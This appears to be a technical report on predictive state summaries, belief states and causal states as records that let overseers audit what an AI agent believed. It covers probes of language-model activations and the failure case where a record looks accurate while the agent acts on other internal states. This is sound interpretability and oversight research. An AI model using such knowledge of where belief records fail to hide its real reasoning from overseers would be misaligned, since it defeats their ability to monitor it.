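# Predictive State Summaries as Auditable Records of an AI Agent's Beliefs

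## What a predictive state summary is and what an audit needs from it

A predictive state summary is a compressed record of an agent's past that keeps only what the agent needs to predict its future observations. The idea comes from research on decision-making under uncertainty, where an agent (such as a robot, a program, or a trained neural network) sees only part of its situation and has to carry information forward from one moment to the next. Researchers developed these summaries to help agents predict and plan, but an overseer might also use them to inspect what an AI agent believed when it acted.

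### An agent that cannot see everything

In the teaching problem *Crying Baby*, an agent looks after a baby and at each step can feed it, sing to it or ignore it. The baby is either hungry or sated, but the agent cannot see which and hears only crying or quiet. When ignored, a hungry baby cries with probability 0.8 and a sated baby with probability 0.1. Feeding always sates the baby. Without food, a sated baby becomes hungry with probability 0.1 per step.

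Hunger here is the hidden state, and crying or quiet is the observation. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. The standard formal model for such situations is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations and three functions. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. The observation function O gives the probability of each observation, given the action and the state it leads to. The reward function scores actions in states.

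An agent in a POMDP needs memory because the same observation can mean different things depending on what came before it. In this problem, crying is strong evidence of hunger after the agent has ignored the baby, but no evidence right after a feed, because feeding always sates the baby. An agent that responded only to the latest sound would treat the two cries alike.

The usual form of memory is a belief state: a probability distribution over the hidden states, given the history. Write b(s) for the probability that the agent currently gives to state s. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ follows from Bayes' rule:

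b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief, the factor O weights each resulting state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose the agent starts at even odds, ignores the baby and hears crying. Ignoring the baby raises the probability of hunger from 0.50 to 0.55, because a sated baby may have become hungry. After the cry, the hungry state has a weight of 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 and the sated state has a weight of 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045. Dividing 0.44 by the total of 0.485 gives a probability of about 0.91 that the baby is hungry. If the baby had been quiet, the probability would have fallen to about 0.21.

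A correctly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it predicts the future as well as the whole history does. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the most probable state alone is generally not enough to act on. Recording only "hungry" would hide the difference between a probability of 0.55 before the cry and 0.91 after it, and an agent might reasonably feed in one case and wait in the other. A sufficient statistic can also omit much of the history. After any feed, the belief in hunger is zero, whether the baby had cried for one step or fifty. An overseer who wants to know whether the agent neglected the baby therefore also needs a log of events.

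### Two ways to summarize the same past

The figure of 0.91 is the probability of hunger, which neither the agent nor anyone else in the problem observes. It has meaning only within a model that contains a state labeled "hungry". We can also summarize the same past by predicting what the agent would hear next. After the cry, the probability of crying at the next step is 0.74 if the agent ignores the baby again, 0.82 if it sings and 0.10 if it feeds the baby.

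In 2001 Littman, Sutton and Singh, in *Predictive Representations of State*, proposed predictions of this sort as a full alternative to the belief state. They use the word test for a possible future sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. Each test is, in their description, an experiment that someone could perform on the system. A list of predictions qualifies as a state when it is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the prediction of every other test follows from it. (Tests that do this job are core tests; finding them is a matter of linear algebra.)

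In the baby example, one prediction determines the others. The probability of crying if ignored is 0.17 + 0.63 × the probability of hunger, so anyone who has the model can convert a 0.74 probability of crying into a 0.91 probability of hunger, and back. The probability of crying if fed is 0.10 after every history, so it contains no information about the past.

Even if the two summaries carry the same information, they differ in what evidence could show an overseer that they are wrong. The overseer can collect the occasions on which the agent predicted crying with probability 0.74 and then ignored the baby, and count how often the baby cried. Such counts can't test the 0.91 probability of hunger without further assumptions about how hungry babies behave. The drawback of the predictive summary is that the overseer probably cared about hunger in the first place. The overseer also can't check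 the prediction about ignoring the baby when the agent feeds it instead.

### What "belief" can mean for an AI system

Kaelbling and colleagues split the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief state, and a policy, which maps the belief state to actions. An overseer could read the belief state as it passes from the estimator to the policy. A trained neural network has no such labeled connection, and it is unclear whether anything in it should be called a belief.

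Philosophical theories differ on what counts as a belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version of the dispositional view, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true. Interpretationists attribute a belief to a system when doing so predicts its actions well enough, assuming the system is rational. Representationalists have a stricter standard, requiring an internal state that carries the content and functions as a belief. This standard is the most useful for an audit, because the aim is to compare an entry in a record with something inside the agent.

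In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) develop such a standard for large language models (LLMs). They look inside the network partly because the classic ways of eliciting human beliefs depend on payment, which a language model cannot collect. For example, a person who prefers a dollar if it rains to a dollar if it snows reveals that they think rain is more likely.

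The main tool for looking inside a network is the probe, a simple model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from the network's internal activations. The probe receives only those activations, not the text that produced them. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, researchers often take the activations from the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to at each token (a word or piece of a word). *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), for example, uses linear regressions as probes to predict the correct belief state of a simulated process from the residual stream. It fits them on 1,000 token positions and scores them on 4,000 others.

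A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein give four further criteria for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of these to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. This matters because beliefs can explain a model's success only if a fair number of them are true. But a probe can easily be accurate by accident. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that separated true from false sentences with high accuracy, on data without negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had picked up something that matched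 truth on the original sentences but not on the negated ones.

Coherence requires that the decoded beliefs roughly obey logic and the probability axioms, and that they stay about the same when a statement is reworded. Researchers can test this without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to one. However, the test lets too much through, since probabilities that track what most Westerners believe may pass nearly as well as probabilities that track what is true.

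Uniformity requires that one decoding rule work across subjects, so that a probe fitted on statements about cities can also be trusted on statements about medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this requirement on practical grounds but acknowledge some weak evidence against it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found cases where the direction that separates true from false differed even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. The final requirement, use, is that the model's output depend on the representation in the way it should depend on a belief. Researchers can test this by pushing the internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity. A model that was about to recommend an umbrella should then recommend something else.

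Two years later, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They report strong accuracy in large models, moderate coherence, and reliable changes in behavior when they steered activations along the probe's direction. They also report that training probes on diverse data produced truth directions that held across domains.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that results of this kind can establish belief. Their main worry is acceptance, a state in which an agent acts as if something were settled without believing it. For example, the baby's minder might have orders to treat every cry as hunger, to be on the safe side. The minder's "hungry" state would guide action, occur across domains and cohere with other states, just as a belief would. But acceptance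 shifts with the stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays the same when the stakes change. To tell them apart, a tester has to make a needless feed more harmful, keep the evidence the same and see whether the "hungry" state changes.

The objection is a good one, but the probe can still serve as one instrument among several. Behavioral evidence is also less scarce than Herrmann and Levinstein assumed in 2024, when they wrote that language models had few ways of acting on the world. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models for 16 outputs, some of them probability estimates and others decisions, on each of 500 cases in three domains, including screening patients for kidney disease and identifying the werewolf in a party game. They then inferred a numerical degree of belief for each case from some of the outputs and used it to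 predict the rest. For highly capable models, it ranked the held-out outputs correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons, where chance gives 50. In the best models, one plainly stated probability recovered over 90 percent of that predictive power.

Weaker models did worse. Their decisions still tracked the inferred belief but didn't switch at the threshold given in the instructions, and they often required more confidence when the same choice was framed as a bet. A stated probability can therefore help predict a model's decisions without being the number the model acts on.

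In the same study, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which line of reasoning the model had happened to follow. A belief record therefore has to belong to a particular run with its own history, since a description of what the model believes in general would miss much of what drives the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how beliefs should change within a run. For an agent in a POMDP, the update formula provides a definite standard, because the old belief, the action and the observation together determine the new belief.

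### Five requirements on a belief record

In this report, a belief record is the stored summary that an overseer inspects as an account of the agent's beliefs. For an audit, it must meet five requirements.

1. An overseer can read it. The entries have a meaning that a person, or a tool the person trusts, can state.
2. It omits nothing that the agent's predictions depend on.
3. It reports the agent's beliefs and not merely the correct ones. If the agent is mistaken, the mistake appears in the record.
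4. The agent acts on it. A change in the record's content, made inside the agent, changes what the agent does.
5. An overseer can check its entries afterwards against what happened.

The fourth requirement is Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. Their uniformity criterion supports the first requirement, since a record that needs a new decoding rule for every topic is hardly readable. Their accuracy criterion helps researchers find a belief-like representation in the first place, but it is deliberately left out here because an overseer needs the record most when the agent is wrong.

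A record can easily meet some of these requirements and fail others. A dump of all the network's activations omits nothing and drives every action, but no one can read it. A single line giving the probability that the baby is hungry is readable, and the agent may well use it to decide when to feed the baby. But if the agent also tracks, elsewhere in its network, whether the baby has an earache, then its predictions of crying depend on something the record leaves out.

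The third requirement is the easiest to miss, because a record can violate it and still be readable and correct. Suppose an overseer who knows the true probabilities runs the Bayesian update alongside the agent and records the result, 0.91, as the agent's belief. If the agent has wrongly learned that sated babies cry half the time when ignored, it arrives at about 0.66 from the same history. The record then misstates the agent's belief, even though 0.91 is the correct probability. Probes trained on correct belief states carry a related risk, since the probe may do part of the computation that the agent never did.

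Good behavior does not guarantee a good record either. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) studied recurrent networks that learn from reward alone, on small tasks where the optimal belief state is computable. They tried to translate the networks' internal states into the optimal belief states and back, then compared how each evolved and what return it earned. Some networks reached the optimal policy even though their internal states matched the compact optimal belief poorly. Conversely, a network could hold an accurate, legible belief in one set of activations but choose its actions from another. That record would look correct to anyone who read it but fail the fourth requirement, and only an intervention would reveal the failure.

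The first and fifth requirements are in tension. People ask about named facts, such as whether the baby is hungry, which later observations often can't settle. A record of predictions is easier to check, at least for the actions the agent goes on to take, but an overseer who asks about hunger and gets the odds of crying still has to work out what those odds imply about hunger.

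## How to write a belief record as predictions of tests

The overseer keeps a belief record as predictions by storing the predicted probabilities of a short list of tests and updating them after every step. Both the list and the update rules come from a table of the predicted probability of every test after every history.

### The table of all histories and all tests

The notation p(t | h) means the prediction of a test t, such as "ignore, cry, sing, quiet", after history h. This prediction doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to choose the test's actions, so *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon, 2009) treats those actions as interventions.

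Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, a paper first presented in 2004, arrange all these predictions in one infinite table, the system-dynamics matrix. Each row is a history and each column is a test. Here is a small corner of the matrix for the crying baby, starting from even odds of hunger. (When the agent sings, a hungry baby cries with probability 0.9 and a sated baby never does.)

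| History so far | ignore, cry | ignore, quiet | sing, cry | feed, cry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.485 | 0.515 | 0.495 | 0.100 |
| ignore, cry | 0.742 | 0.258 | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| ignore, quiet | 0.305 | 0.695 | 0.263 | 0.100 |
| feed, quiet | 0.170 | 0.830 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

The columns are redundant because every other column, however long its test, is a weighted sum of the two "ignore" columns, and its weights are the same in every row. For example, the prediction for "feed, cry" is 0.1 times the sum of the two "ignore" predictions. The prediction for "sing, cry" is 1.157 times the prediction for "ignore, cry" minus 0.129 times the prediction for "ignore, quiet".

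The number of columns needed to build all the others is the rank of the matrix, and Singh and colleagues call it the linear dimension of the system. The baby problem has linear dimension two. Any set of tests whose columns do the job is a set of core tests, and their predictions after a given history make up the predictive state. (One prediction was enough to work out the others in the previous section, but only with the help of an added constant. In the linear version, the constant comes from the second test, because the two "ignore" predictions always sum to 1.)

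In general, if q₁ to qₖ are the core tests, then every test t has weights m₁ to mₖ such that, for every history h,

p(t | h) = m₁ p(q₁ | h) + … + mₖ p(qₖ | h)

The weights depend on the test but not on the history, so once the overseer has them, it can predict as well from the k stored numbers as from the full history.

The same weights also keep the record up to date. Suppose the agent takes action a and observes o. The new prediction for a core test q is

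p(q | h a o) = p(a o q | h) ÷ p(a o | h)

where "a o q" is the longer test that begins with a and o and continues with q. Both terms on the right are predictions of tests at the old history, so both are weighted sums of the old entries. In the baby problem, the probability of crying twice in a row if ignored twice is 0.818 times the "ignore, cry" entry minus 0.072 times the "ignore, quiet" entry. At the start this comes to 0.360. Dividing by 0.485, the probability of the cry that the agent has just heard, gives 0.742, as in the table. The calculation doesn't mention hunger at any point.

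Singh and colleagues treat the matrix as the system itself and fill it with true probabilities. A record of an agent's beliefs needs the agent's own predictions instead. An agent that wrongly expects sated babies to cry half the time has a different matrix, with different weights. Its predictions must also be consistent with each other. For any fixed sequence of actions, the probabilities of all possible observation sequences must sum to one, and the prediction of a test must equal the sum of the predictions of its one-step continuations. If a trained network's predictions break these rules, no set of weights will reproduce them exactly, and the overseer should check for this before trusting the format.

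### Why the list can be short

Littman and colleagues proved that any environment a finite POMDP can describe has a linear record with no more tests than the smallest such POMDP has states. Their proof also gives a method for finding the tests.

Each test has an outcome vector, which lists the probability that the test succeeds from each hidden state. The prediction for a test after any history is the dot product of the belief state and the test's outcome vector. If one test's outcome vector is a weighted sum of others, then its prediction is the same weighted sum of their predictions after every history. With n hidden states, each vector has n entries, so at most n of the vectors can be linearly independent.

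The search begins with the one-step tests and keeps each one whose outcome vector is linearly independent of those already kept. It then extends each kept test by putting every possible pair of action and observation in front of it, and keeps the extensions that pass the same check. It stops when no extension passes, because longer tests can't add anything either. If the outcome vector of a test t is a weighted sum of the kept tests' vectors, then putting an action a and observation o in front of t gives a sum of the extended tests' vectors with the same weights, and each of those vectors is already a combination of kept ones. The search runs in polynomial time and never needs a test longer than n steps.

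### The float/reset system

Littman and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has five positions in a row and starts in the rightmost one. The action f (float) moves the system one position left or right with equal probability, or leaves it in place if the move would take it off the end. The agent always observes 0 after a float. The action r (reset) moves the system to the rightmost position, and the agent observes 1 if the system was already there and 0 otherwise. In the notation for tests, r1 means "reset and see 1", and f0r1 means "float and see 0, then reset and see 1".

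| Floats since reset | Belief over the five positions, left to right | r1 | f0r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0, 0.125, 0.125, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.0625, 0.0625, 0.25, 0.25, 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |

The prediction for r1 is the probability of being in the rightmost position. It falls after every second float and approaches 0.2, its value when all five positions are equally likely. A record of a fixed number of recent steps cannot reproduce this prediction, however long the record is, because the prediction depends on the number of floats since the last reset, which has no limit.

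The r1 prediction is 0.5 after one float and after two, although the belief states differ, so it isn't enough by itself. Adding f0r1 separates the two cases, since the pair is (0.5, 0.5) after one float and (0.5, 0.375) after two. The pair identifies the number of floats in every case, so two predictions are a sufficient statistic for a system with five hidden states. But no linear formula produces the next pair from the current one, so an overseer would have to look up the current pair in the infinite series and read off the next.

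The linear version needs five tests. The search keeps f0 and r0 among the one-step tests, because f1 never happens and the r1 vector is the f0 vector minus the r0 vector. It then adds f0r0, f0f0r0 and f0f0f0r0. From the reset state their predictions are 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.625. After a float, most of the update is just relabeling: the new prediction for r0 is the old one for f0r0, and so on. Only the longest test needs a calculation. Its new prediction is

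0.250 p(f0 | h) − 0.0625 p(r0 | h) + 0.750 p(f0f0r0 | h)

From the reset state this gives 0.250 × 1 − 0.0625 × 0 + 0.750 × 0.5 = 0.625. The belief state gives the same value, since after four floats the system is away from the rightmost position with probability 1 − 0.375. The formula printed in the paper instead applies 0.250 to r0 and −0.0625 to f0r0, which would give 0.344. A reset is even easier to process, because it returns all five entries to their starting values whatever the agent observes.

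### Exact records without a finite set of hidden states

A POMDP with k states has a linear dimension of at most k, because each row of its matrix is a mixture of k fixed rows, one for each hidden state. Singh and colleagues point out that some systems have an exact linear record with a few entries, even though no POMDP with finitely many states can describe them.

The example comes from *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series* (Jaeger, 2000). Observable operator models, or OOMs, generalize hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs without a choice of action. Each possible observation has its own matrix, called an operator. When an observation occurs, the model multiplies the current state vector by that observation's operator and rescales the result. A hidden Markov model can be written in this form using only non-negative entries. Jaeger also allows negative entries,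 as long as every sequence of observations still gets a non-negative probability. *Links Between Multiplicity Automata, Observable Operator Models and Predictive State Representations* (Thon and Jaeger, 2015) explains that predictive state representations extend the idea to systems with actions. According to *Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory* (2026), OOMs are now a standard tool for learning hidden Markov models and POMDPs from limited data.

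Jaeger's example, the probability clock, has a three-dimensional state and two observations, a and b. Each a rotates the state by a fixed angle and each b sends it back to the start, so the probability of another a rises and falls with the number of a's since the last b. In a hidden Markov model, every belief is a mixture of finitely many hidden states, which we can picture as the corners of a polygon. The update for a must map this polygon into itself. A rotation can't do that if its angle is not a rational multiple of π, so no finite hidden Markov model can reproduce the clock. *Expressiveness and Learning of Hidden Quantum Markov Models* (2019) gives the general condition: an observable operator model (OOM) has a finite hidden Markov equivalent exactly when finitely many vectors generate the cone in which its states lie.

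An agent in such a world could keep an exact three-number record that nobody could translate into probabilities over a finite list of hidden states. I do not expect many practical cases to be this extreme, but this example shows that a predictive record is not always a restatement of a more basic belief state.

Negative entries also make it impossible to tell by inspection whether a set of operators will always produce valid probabilities. Jaeger calls the non-negativity condition "useless for deciding or constructing" models. For example, *An improved probability clock* (Jaeger, 2012) reported that the probability clock's published starting vector gives negative "probabilities" for some rotation angles. The error had gone unnoticed for years despite frequent citation, and a different starting vector fixed it. *Norm observable operator models* argues that the problem of negative probabilities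 has kept OOMs from replacing hidden Markov models in practice, and proposes a variant that computes probabilities with a nonlinear function instead.

### Fixing the format

Core tests are not unique. For the float/reset system, Singh and colleagues use r1, f0r1, f0f0r1, f0f0f0r1 and f0f0f0f0r1, whose predictions start at 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375. These carry the same information as the five tests that the search found, but the numbers differ. An overseer who compares records from two versions of an agent therefore has to fix the list of tests and their order in advance, or a change of format could look like a change of belief. The slides of the *OOM tutorial* show that infinitely many equivalent models of the same dimension exist, and that a procedure can decide whether any two models are equivalent. The overseer can use this procedure if two records arrive in different formats.

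Only the predictions in a record are probabilities. The weights have no simple interpretation. For example, the weight of −0.129 on "ignore, quiet" in the formula for "sing, cry" would change if the overseer replaced the other core test, so it doesn't mean that a quiet baby makes crying less likely by that amount.

The list may also need to cover more than one course of action. Singh and colleagues describe a system that moves from a starting state to one of three others at random and then returns. On the way back, action a reveals only whether the system was in state 1, and action b reveals only whether it was in state 2. A record that predicts only the results of a can't distinguish states 2 and 3, so it can't predict the result of b. Jaeger's version of OOMs for systems with actions has this limitation when its entries are predictions, because all its tests must use the same sequence of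 actions. An overseer who asks only about the agent's planned course of action could miss beliefs that matter for the alternatives.

A shorter list of tests is not always easier to use. Singh and colleagues cite a k-bit register in which the agent sees only the leftmost bit. The agent can flip that bit or rotate the register either way. A linear record needs 2ᵏ tests and a nonlinear one needs only k + 1, so a ten-bit register takes 1,024 tests or 11. The shorter record is much easier to read, but the overseer also has to understand the nonlinear functions that give every other prediction. The shorter record can also be sensitive to small errors. In the two-test record for float/reset, the r1 prediction is 0.2007 after 30 floats and 0.2005 after 32, so rounding to two decimals would erase the difference. Little is lost in that case, because the futures after 30 and 32 floats are also almost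 the same.

### Recording only the tests of interest

An overseer rarely needs every prediction. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) stresses that a predictive state is always relative to a chosen target, and that a coarser summary may be enough for a narrower task. In *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model*, Talvitie and Singh (2014) study models that have to predict only a few tests of interest.

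The main example is Three Card Monte, in which a dealer shows the player an ace among three cards, turns the cards over and keeps swapping pairs. To win, the player needs to predict, for each of the three cards, whether turning it over would reveal the ace. A complete model must also predict which cards the dealer will swap next, and that could be arbitrarily complicated. A model limited to the three predictions about the ace takes the swaps as input without predicting them. It has three states, one for each position of the ace, however the dealer chooses the swaps.

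Talvitie and Singh tested this with a dealer who tends to choose the pair swapped least often so far, which gives the full system an infinite linear dimension. The restricted models eventually made no prediction errors. A 30-state POMDP trained on the same data couldn't predict the ace's position accurately, and a player that used its predictions lost more often than it won.

However, the predictions of interest may not contain enough information to compute their own next values. Talvitie and Singh also consider a ball that bounces back and forth along a strip of pixels, where the only question is whether it will reach one marked pixel at the next step. When the ball is next to the mark, the model has to distinguish arriving from leaving. Their restricted model has three states, two of which make the same prediction. The belief record should also distinguish these two states, because the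 agent's later predictions depend on the difference and a log of only the answers to the overseer's question would omit it.

Restricting the list of tests can make a model more complex. Talvitie and Singh prove that their kind of model has infinite linear dimension whenever the predictions of interest take infinitely many values. This applies to float/reset, where r1 takes a new value after every second float. An overseer interested only in r1 would do better to keep the full five-test record, which is finite and linear. Restricting the list works best when the questions depend on a small, separable part of the hidden state, such as the position of the ace.

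### Estimating the record from data

So far the weights have come from a known model. Without one, they have to be estimated from data, and spectral methods are the standard way to do this. The algorithm of Boots and colleagues works as follows.

1. Choose a large collection of tests and sort the possible histories into groups. The collection can be much larger than a set of core tests.
2. Estimate how often each group of histories occurs, and how often it occurs and a given test then succeeds. For each action and observation, also estimate how often a group occurs, the action produces that observation, and a test then succeeds.
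3. Arrange the joint probabilities of histories and tests in a matrix. This is a finite piece of the system-dynamics matrix, weighted by how common the histories are. Use a singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions of variation in a matrix, and keep the n strongest.
4. Use linear algebra to compute the starting state, an update matrix for each action and observation, and a vector that rescales the result after each update.

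If the system has finite linear dimension and n is set correctly, the estimates converge to the true parameters, up to a linear change of coordinates, as the amount of data grows. Unlike the usual methods for fitting a POMDP, the algorithm can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

The n numbers in the learned state are mixtures of test predictions and can lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so an auditor can't read them as probabilities. Multiplying them by the matrix of directions from step 3 gives the predictions of the chosen tests, and the belief record should contain those predictions.

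Boots and colleagues tried the method on a simulated robot in a square arena with colored walls and an obstacle in the middle. The robot saw only the raw values from a 16-by-16-pixel color camera. They collected 10,000 short runs of seven random actions each and learned a state with five dimensions. The robot then used only the learned model to plan a route to a close-up view of the blue wall. The robot succeeded from 78 of 100 random starting points, with paths close to the shortest possible. In the other 22 trials it got stuck repeating actions that canceled out, such as turning left and then right.

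The result shows that five numbers can summarize a stream of images well enough to act on, but it is weaker evidence that they form a complete record. Boots and colleagues chose five dimensions because that was the smallest number that produced good routes, so the state may omit details that matter for predictions but not for this goal. To interpret the state, they plotted it and colored each point by the image with the highest probability under the model, which revealed the layout of the arena. The model primarily describes the arena, and it counts as a record of the robot's beliefs because the robot planned with it. If the same model were fitted to the logs of an agent that works differently, it would describe that agent's surroundings but might not describe its beliefs.

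Talvitie and Singh note that simple counting gives unbiased predictions only if the choice of actions doesn't depend on earlier observations. Most useful agents do choose actions based on what they have observed. Suppose the baby's minder ignores the baby once, then feeds it if it cries and ignores it again if it is quiet. The log will contain two "ignore" actions in a row only when the baby was quiet after the first. Counting would then put the probability of two quiet steps at 0.70, when the correct figure is 0.36, starting from even odds that the baby is hungry. Estimates from ordinary operating logs therefore need a correction for the agent's policy, or the logs need to include periods in which the agent acts at random.

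Another difficulty is that rich observations, such as camera images or text, may never repeat exactly, so probabilities can't be estimated by counting. Boots, Gretton and Gordon (2013), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings of Predictive State Representations*, replace counts with measures of similarity between sequences. *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states* (2026) instead uses a small number of random features to tell predictive states apart. *PROMETHEUS* (2026), a system that builds inspectable predictive states from research literature and company filings, has too little evidence to estimate a probability for some entries, so it scores how well the text supports the prediction. A belief record that contained both probabilities and support scores would need to label them, since a support score of 0.7 doesn't mean that the predicted result will occur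 70% of the time.

Even with plenty of data, small errors in the update matrices can compound until the record contains negative probabilities or entries that grow without limit. Downey, Hefny and Gordon (2017) explain in *Practical Learning of Predictive State Representations* that spectral methods fit each update to the states in the training data. In use, the model applies the updates to its own slightly wrong output, which can lead to states unlike any it was fitted on. Boots and colleagues suggest raising any negative probability to a small positive threshold. This keeps the agent running, but an overseer should also log the original value, because a negative probability is a clear sign that the record has failed.

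Downey and colleagues' remedy is to start from the spectral estimate, then run the model forward and adjust the update matrices by gradient descent to bring its predictions closer to what happened next. On data from a 20-state hidden Markov model and on English text, this made next-step predictions more accurate and reduced the number and size of wildly wrong states. When they started from random matrices instead, most states improved but a few became far worse. The median error therefore fell while the mean error rose, and an overseer who checked only typical entries would have concluded that the record was improving.

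## How much of the past the record must keep

A record of the agent's entire history contains everything its predictions depend on, but nobody could read it after a million steps. The overseer therefore needs to know which parts of the history the record can omit. Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how systems store information about their past, has a rule for this, which Crutchfield (2017) states in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*: "Do not distinguish histories that lead to the same predictions of the future."

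### Grouping histories by their futures

*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) uses an example called the golden mean process, a random sequence of 0s and 1s. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0, the next symbol is always 1. All histories that end in the same symbol give the same probabilities for all future sequences, so a predictor only has to remember the last symbol.

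The two groups of histories are the causal states of this process. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, define them with an equivalence relation. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent if

P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

for every future sequence of every length, and a causal state is a set of all the histories that are equivalent to one another. They use "causal" in a very weak sense, meaning only that a state fixes the probabilities of what follows it. For an agent that acts, two histories are equivalent if they give the same prediction for every test. (Barnett and Crutchfield work out the theory for processes with inputs, which covers an agent's actions.) In the baby problem, all histories that end with a feed belong to one causal state.

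The causal states of a process and the probabilities of moving between them make up its ε-machine. The ε-machine can run without the history because the current causal state and the next observation determine the next causal state. To see why, suppose the same observation follows two equivalent histories. If some future had different probabilities after the two extended histories, then that observation followed by that future would have had different probabilities after the original histories, and they would not have been equivalent.

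### Sufficient, minimal and unique

Shalizi and Crutchfield compare the causal states with every other way of dividing histories into groups. They measure uncertainty by entropy, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out a value, and prove three theorems.

The causal states are sufficient, meaning that someone who knows the state learns nothing more about the future from the full history. This is because all histories in a causal state give the same probabilities for the future. No summary can predict better than the history it comes from, so none can predict better than the causal states.

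The causal states are also minimal. If another grouping put histories from two causal states into one group, its prediction for that group would be a mixture of two different distributions, and a mixture has more entropy than its components have on average. In the golden mean process, a predictor that ignored the last symbol would always give a 1 a probability of 2/3, leaving 0.918 bits of uncertainty per symbol. Using the last symbol reduces the average to 0.667 bits. A grouping that predicts as well as the causal states can therefore split a causal state into smaller groups, but it cannot put histories from different causal states together. The causal state can then always be worked out from the group, which makes it a minimal sufficient statistic.

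Finally, the causal states are unique. If another way of grouping pasts predicts equally well, a past's group determines its causal state. If the groups also have no more entropy than the causal states, they can't contain any further information, so the causal state also determines the group, and the two groupings differ only in their labels.

The theorems don't specify how to label states, so a record that read "state 4071" could meet all three and still be useless to a reader. The full history is also sufficient, though Shalizi and Crutchfield call carrying it around "rather bulky and uncomfortable". Sufficiency therefore doesn't guarantee that a record is short or readable, and minimality guarantees only that it is short. Using the predictions of core tests as labels solves the labeling problem, because two histories have the same predictive state exactly when they belong to the same causal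 state.

The causal states are minimal for predicting futures of every length. An overseer who cares only about the next ten steps could merge more histories, but the merged record might lack the information needed to update it, as with the bouncing ball in the previous section.

### Measuring how much the record stores

The statistical complexity of a process is the entropy of its causal states:

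C = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the long-run share of time that the process spends in causal state s. The golden mean process spends 2/3 of its time in the state "last symbol 1" and 1/3 in "last symbol 0", so its statistical complexity is 0.390 + 0.528 = 0.918 bits. A coin with a known bias has a statistical complexity of zero, because past tosses don't help predict the next one. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 is perfectly predictable, but a predictor needs one bit to track which symbol comes next.

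A predictor may need to store more information than the past contains about the future. In the golden mean process, the past contains only about 0.25 bits of information about the future, but a predictor has to store 0.918 bits to use it. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the information shared between past and future never exceeds this required memory, called the statistical complexity.

Statistical complexity also measures only the amount of memory, not its content. In Barnett and Crutchfield's even process, 1s always come in blocks of even length, and after an even number of 1s the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. This process also has two causal states, occupied 2/3 and 1/3 of the time, and a complexity of 0.918 bits. But the predictor must track whether the current run of 1s is odd or even, and no fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to tell.

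The number of causal states can also be infinite. In the baby problem, each further quiet step after a feed leads to a slightly different probability of hunger, and so to a new causal state. The predictive state still needs only two numbers, which take different values in each causal state.

These results assume that the overseer knows the exact probability of every sequence. Crutchfield warns that every method of finding the causal states can mislead when data is limited. One common method often produces more states as the data grows, so a rising count may reflect the method rather than a change in the agent. Crutchfield recommends a Bayesian method that scores a list of candidate machines by how well they explain the data.

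### Merging removes the reasons for a belief

Suppose an agent has to judge whether a door is locked, starting from even odds. Sensor A is right 90% of the time. Sensors B and C are each right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. In one run the agent receives only A's report, "locked", which puts the odds at 9 to 1. In another it receives only B's and C's reports, both "locked", which also put the odds at 9 to 1 (3 × 3). If the sensors never report again, the two histories give the same predictions and belong to the same causal state. The minimal record contains a probability of 0.9 in both cases.

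The overseer then finds out that sensor A was broken and always reported "locked". The agent had no good reason to move from 0.5 in the first run, but 0.9 was reasonable in the second. The overseer can't tell from the record which run this was. Later entries won't help, because equivalent histories stay equivalent whatever follows them.

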